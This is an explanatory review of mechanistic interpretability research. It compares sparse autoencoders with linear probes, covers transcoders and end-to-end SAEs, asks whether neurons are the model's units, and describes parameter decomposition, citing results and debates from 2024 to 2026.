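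Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents and left nothing out, he argued, probes built on a few of them might not generalise much better than dense ones. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use. Choosing latents this way would help most when nobody can collect data that separates the intended signal from a misleading one.

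Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied in the same exchange that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, and that it would have been acceptable for them to do only slightly worse than linear probes. He thought the large gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were bad.

Marks is right about the sparse probes, but the argument doesn't explain the reconstruction result. A perfect SAE would leave nothing out, so a dense probe would do as well on its reconstructions as on the original activations. The loss of 0.04 to 0.05 on new prompts therefore shows a defect in these SAEs, but it doesn't show that the model uses the missing information.

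A reader of the DeepMind study raised a related objection: the model may have its own concept that nearly matches the human label. Suppose the model's concept of a harmful request agrees with the labels on 98% of the training prompts but only 90% of the new ones. A latent that captures the model's concept exactly will be marked wrong on 10% of the new prompts, while a dense probe trained on the labels can use other directions to correct for the difference. The latent would then score worse because it matches the model's concept, even though it would be the better choice for predicting the model's behaviour. The reader suggested predicting something the model does, such as whether it will refuse, instead of a human label.

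Kantamneni and colleagues studied a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found a latent that was active on many ungrammatical sentences mislabelled as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent did considerably better than logistic regression trained on the original labels. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

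The discussion of Kantamneni and Engels's *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) also included the more technical complaint that the experiments used the same layer for every task, although a model may represent some concepts clearly only at other layers. A dense probe can make up for this by combining many weakly related directions, which a sparse probe can't do. One participant, who had hoped SAEs would be more broadly useful, conceded that the results were compatible with SAEs faithfully capturing the model's concepts but missing the ones people want.

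### Reading information and using it

The dense probe's success is also weak evidence of what the model computes with. The algebra that helps explain readable latents in random networks applies to probes too. Suppose a probe with weights w reads a concept from x. If a layer multiplies x by an invertible matrix W, even a random one, a probe on the output with weights (W⁻¹)ᵀw gets the same score. So a probe can read a concept from a layer that did nothing with it. The network very likely helped make harmful intent easy to read at layer 20, because a disguised request is hard to recognise from its individual words. But a probe trained at that layer doesn't show whether any later layer uses the result.

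A probe that classifies well doesn't necessarily find the direction along which the model represents a concept. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and n is an unrelated quantity. The weights (1, −1) recover c because they subtract n. But the concept changes only the first coordinate, so its direction is (1, 0). A commenter on the DeepMind study reported that, in earlier experiments, directions from linear probes classified well but didn't work for steering a model or removing a concept, while the difference between average activations with and without the concept worked for both.

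So an SAE could do worse than a linear probe in this comparison even if it had found the model's features, and it could do better by finding only patterns in the text. The DeepMind team saw how the second could happen while preparing its data. In an early version of the dataset, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. It classified the prompts so well because only the harmless ones contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions.

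The team corrected the formatting before its main comparison. This made the comparison harder for SAEs, since a dense probe trained on the uncorrected data would presumably have learned the same shortcuts. Smith and colleagues remarked that SAEs had been useful for "investigating datasets as much as models". They also pointed out that an SAE for one model can help check data meant for another, because only the data matters for this purpose.

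Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One latent separated the two fairly well, with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers also found this problem with logistic regression, by running the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it scored highest. SAEs were still easier to use for finding shortcuts, partly because their latents already had descriptions. A single probe might also miss a shortcut that is only the second or third most important pattern in the data.

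### SAEs as tools for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that most of the conflicting evidence about SAEs is explained by the difference between finding an unexpected pattern, such as the question-mark pattern, and detecting a concept chosen in advance. In the tasks where SAEs did badly, including detection, steering and making a model forget a subject, the researcher names the concept at the start. SAEs do better when the researcher wants to learn which concepts matter.

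In one example, researchers trained an SAE on vectors representing news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged, and had a language model describe them. They used the descriptions as hypotheses about what attracts readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did, and human raters found them more helpful. Researchers can test such a hypothesis by labelling headlines directly, without the SAE, so an unreliable latent does less harm than it would in a detector.

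The headline example needs only patterns in the text, and it would work just as well if the model that produced the vectors never used those patterns. The other main example is about a model's computation. Anthropic researchers found a component for "rabbit" active before a model wrote a line of verse ending in that word, and used interventions to confirm that the model was planning the rhyme. They used a kind of transcoder, which learns from the model's computation as well as its activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues group such methods with SAEs, so their case for discovery doesn't separate features that reflect the model's computation from features that reflect only its data.

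They also acknowledge some successes with known concepts, especially when cost matters. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) mentions a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data. The team still judges the prediction about generalisation to be mostly false. It calls SAEs powerful for finding unexpected things in a model, but recommends building a dataset when there is already a clear question. It also describes SAEs as about representations, not mechanisms.

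DeepMind kept working with SAEs after making them a lower priority. Smith and Nanda supervised a project, published in December 2025, that presents SAEs as a toolkit for analysing data. That same month, Google DeepMind released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that fundamental SAE research was no longer a priority. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Gemma Scope 2* that the release responded to a surge of work using SAEs to study circuits and model behaviour. Google DeepMind's public announcement was more enthusiastic, comparing the tools to a microscope for seeing what models are thinking about.

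Nanda's 2026 posts are about other methods, such as tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic has continued to develop SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* of June 2026 describe them as a valuable tool and introduce a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

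## Do methods trained on the model's computation find its features?

An ordinary SAE's loss has no term for what the network does with an activation. Two main methods add one. An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the model's output, and a transcoder is trained to imitate one of the model's layers. Both keep the sparsity penalty, so either could still learn a sparse description of the data instead of the units the network uses.

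### Preserving the model's output

An end-to-end SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary one. During training, its reconstruction replaces the activation, the rest of the model runs on the reconstruction, and the loss compares the resulting predictions with the original ones. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p(t) be the probability that the original model gives to token t coming next, and q(t) the probability after the replacement. Then

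KL(q, p) = Σ q(t) log(q(t) / p(t)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The training loss is

KL(q, p) + λ‖z‖₁,

and the model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested this method on GPT-2 small. They compared SAEs at a middle layer that did similar damage to the model's predictions:

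| What the SAE has to match | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed more than twice as many active latents as the end-to-end one. Some advantage is unsurprising, since the end-to-end SAE trains on nearly the same quantity that the comparison holds equal. But the gap is large, which suggests that an ordinary SAE uses much of its capacity on variation that hardly affects the output.

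An end-to-end SAE can preserve the model's output while changing how the model computes it. With the end-to-end SAE in place, activations in later layers were much further from their original values than with the ordinary SAE. Two end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds also learned quite different latents, while ordinary SAEs in the same experiment learned similar ones. Apparently, many different dictionaries can produce the same output through different computations.

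Braun and colleagues therefore tried a variant (the last row of the table) whose loss also includes the average squared error in the activations of all later layers. Its latents were similar across seeds, and it kept the later layers' activations about as close to the originals as the ordinary SAE did. Training either kind of end-to-end SAE took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training an ordinary one.

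End-to-end training would help with some of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples. In the MLP layer that computes x², the output depends on only one direction in the space of neuron values. A single latent along that direction preserves the output, so the SAE can ignore the other nine. The coloured shapes example is harder to fix because combined latents such as "red square" and separate latents for colour and shape both give zero KL divergence and zero error in every later layer. The sparsity penalty therefore again determines which latents the SAE learns, and it is still lower for the combinations.

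### Imitating a layer

A transcoder looks like an SAE but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. For an input x, it computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b) and T(x) = Dz + c,

and training minimises

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted a way to trace computation through MLP layers. With an SAE on each side of a layer, a latent in the earlier SAE affects a latent in the later one through thousands of neurons. The effect depends on which neurons the input activates, so a link found on one input may not exist on another.

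With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the links are much simpler. Suppose latent i in an early transcoder has the value zᵢ and the decoder direction dᵢ, and latent j in a later transcoder has the encoder direction eⱼ. Latent i adds the vector zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and latent j reads the stream by taking a dot product with eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j is therefore

zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ).

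Only zᵢ depends on the text. The other factor comes from the transcoders' weights, so researchers can find the strongest links without running the model. They can also take the dot product of eⱼ with every token's embedding to see which tokens activate a latent directly. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to Polish and similar surnames. Links that pass through attention layers need a longer version of the same calculation.

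These links are part of the transcoders, so they describe the model only to the extent that the transcoders imitate it faithfully. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs at a given sparsity. In a blind comparison, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE latents. But SAEs on random networks can also have readable latents, so this result is weak evidence of faithfulness.

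### What imitation leaves open

A reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq's essay pointed out that transcoders have trouble with the example of data on a curve. If an MLP layer only rotates the plane, a transcoder can give each short segment of the curve its own latent, whose decoder direction points to where the rotation sends that segment. The error is small, few latents are active at once, and the links between segments and rotated segments look tidy. But the layer also rotates points far from the curve, and these latents would get those points wrong. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that standard transcoders have both this problem and the colour and shape problem.

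*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends skip transcoders, which have an extra linear path from input to output. This path can reproduce a pure rotation exactly without any latents, but it can't reproduce the nonlinear part of a layer's computation, where the same ambiguity remains.

In an Anthropic toy model from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a nonlinear layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list. It uses two neurons per number, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If one particular list of twenty non-zero numbers appears very often in the data, the layer still handles it with twenty active neurons, one for each number. A transcoder can lower its sparsity penalty by using a single latent that detects the whole list and outputs its absolute values. The transcoder's output is correct, but nothing in the layer detects that list.

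The latents of a cross-layer transcoder can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model of Boolean functions that the sparsity penalty can also reward these transcoders for replacing a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a cross-layer transcoder for an 8-billion-parameter model had more active latents in the first layers than the difficulty of reconstructing those layers would explain. This fits the idea that early latents help reconstruct the outputs of later layers.

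### A language model with known units

To measure how often these failures happen, researchers need a model whose units they already know. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built one in *Sparse Transformer* by training a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest values stay active for each token. The layer's output is therefore the sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron.

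They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the output of one middle layer and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. For each neuron's output vector, they found the most similar decoder direction, then averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The best of 8,192 random directions would typically reach about 0.24 in a space of this size, so both methods did better than chance. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also about a quarter of the SAE's. The transcoder still matched the true vectors better at other sparsity levels and when compared with other SAE designs.

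This is the clearest evidence that training on a layer's computation gets closer to the layer's units. But the model is tiny, its training text is simple, and its units are sparse by design. An ordinary MLP layer has no fixed set of eight active neurons to find. The layer in this test also has almost the same form as the transcoder, so a perfect transcoder would copy its weights. Even under these conditions, the average match was well short of 1.

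### Latents that copy neurons

In ordinary language models, many transcoder latents are near copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A neuron in these models can take large positive or negative values, so they treated each neuron as two candidate units. They counted a latent as a copy if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

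Copies made up a minority of most dictionaries but were active far more often than other latents. In many of the transcoders, they accounted for more than half of all latent activity in late layers. Their share of activity in late layers of Gemma models rose from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 83% at 27 billion. Early layers had few copies. The share was also lower, between 13% and 25%, in the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski themselves trained at one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

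To test faithfulness, they compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives describing how each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. This comparison is a good test for the rotation problem because small changes can move an input off the curve. The layer's Jacobian is the same rotation everywhere, while a latent for one segment responds to changes in only one direction.

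One Gemma transcoder scored about 0.3 for how well its Jacobian matched the layer's, where 1 is a perfect match. The latents that copied neurons scored the same on their own, and the remaining latents scored about 0.05. No sparse replacement could score very high, since only a few latents contribute to its Jacobian at a time. But in late layers, the layer's own most active neurons, with the rest set to zero, matched the full Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did.

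The latents that didn't copy neurons also varied more with the random seed. In a pair of TopK transcoders with 32,000 latents each, 9,800 latents in one had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million latents, there were still only 22,000 matches, about half of them copies. Many of the other latents had barely moved from their random starting directions. Transcoders that instead learn a separate threshold for each latent produced a substantial number of stable latents that weren't copies, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate what those latents do.

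A transcoder's loss can be equally low for two dictionaries that describe the layer very differently. When each encoder direction started near a neuron's direction, 92% of latents ended up at least roughly aligned with a neuron, compared with 11% when the directions started at random. Training also reached the same loss sooner.

Transcoders reconstructed the layer's output better than the most active neurons alone. But with a learned linear correction added to their combined output, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence. Some of what transcoders reconstruct is therefore irrelevant to the model's predictions, as the results from end-to-end SAEs had already suggested. The comparison is somewhat unfair to transcoders because the correction, unlike standard transcoders, was trained partly on KL divergence.

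Transcoder latents were much better than neurons at isolating word pairs. The researchers took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked at the text that most strongly activated the best latent or neuron for each. The text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the latents but for almost none of the neurons. It is unclear whether the model uses these latents. A common phrase is a pattern in the text, and a latent for it can reduce reconstruction error even if the layer handles the phrase with several neurons that also do other things. But the model has to predict what follows a phrase, and the right unit for that could be a combination of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain how far the model truly represents such features.

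### Are neurons the model's units?

Neurons have one clear advantage over latents because the network itself computes them. A researcher who studies neurons can't mistake a pattern added by a second network for part of the original. The usual objection is that each neuron responds to too many unrelated things, but several researchers disputed this in late 2026.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting positive and negative values separately. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one role and how much weak activations matter. Cammarata also argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons with several apparent roles have grown from one concept into related ones. A technical companion,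 *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied computation more directly by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts asking who wrote the Gospel of John. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A description based only on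 the text that activates a neuron can therefore make the neuron's role seem less coherent than it is.

The size of the relevant set of neurons depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire essays, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

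A neuron can also be a real part of the computation without being the best unit for describing it. In the x² example, ten neurons together compute one function, so the simplest graph would have one node for that function. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones, so superposition can arise when a layer has to compress many units. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a possible case in Gemma 3 4B. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings are active at one layer, and transcoder latents that combine two to four neurons isolate "red" more cleanly. But in a study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, the transcoder latents that mattered were copies of neurons, and removing their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

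### Decomposing the weights

Apollo Research began a different approach, parameter decomposition, which splits up the model's weights instead of its activations. The method looks for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Removing the unneeded components, in any combination, should leave the output almost unchanged. This should rule out many patterns that exist only in the data, because each component has to be part of the network's weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that Apollo's original method was impractical because it took too much computation and was too sensitive to training settings. Each component was as large as the whole model, so a thousand components would take a thousand times the memory. Later versions split each weight matrix into simpler pieces, each defined by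 just two vectors. The largest model they have fully decomposed is a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). The pieces needed on a given input remained sufficient even when an adversary chose which of the others to remove. The pieces also gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders did, and the researchers used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. Scale is still the main obstacle, since this model is about a hundredth the size of the 8-billion-parameter models on which researchers now routinely train transcoders.
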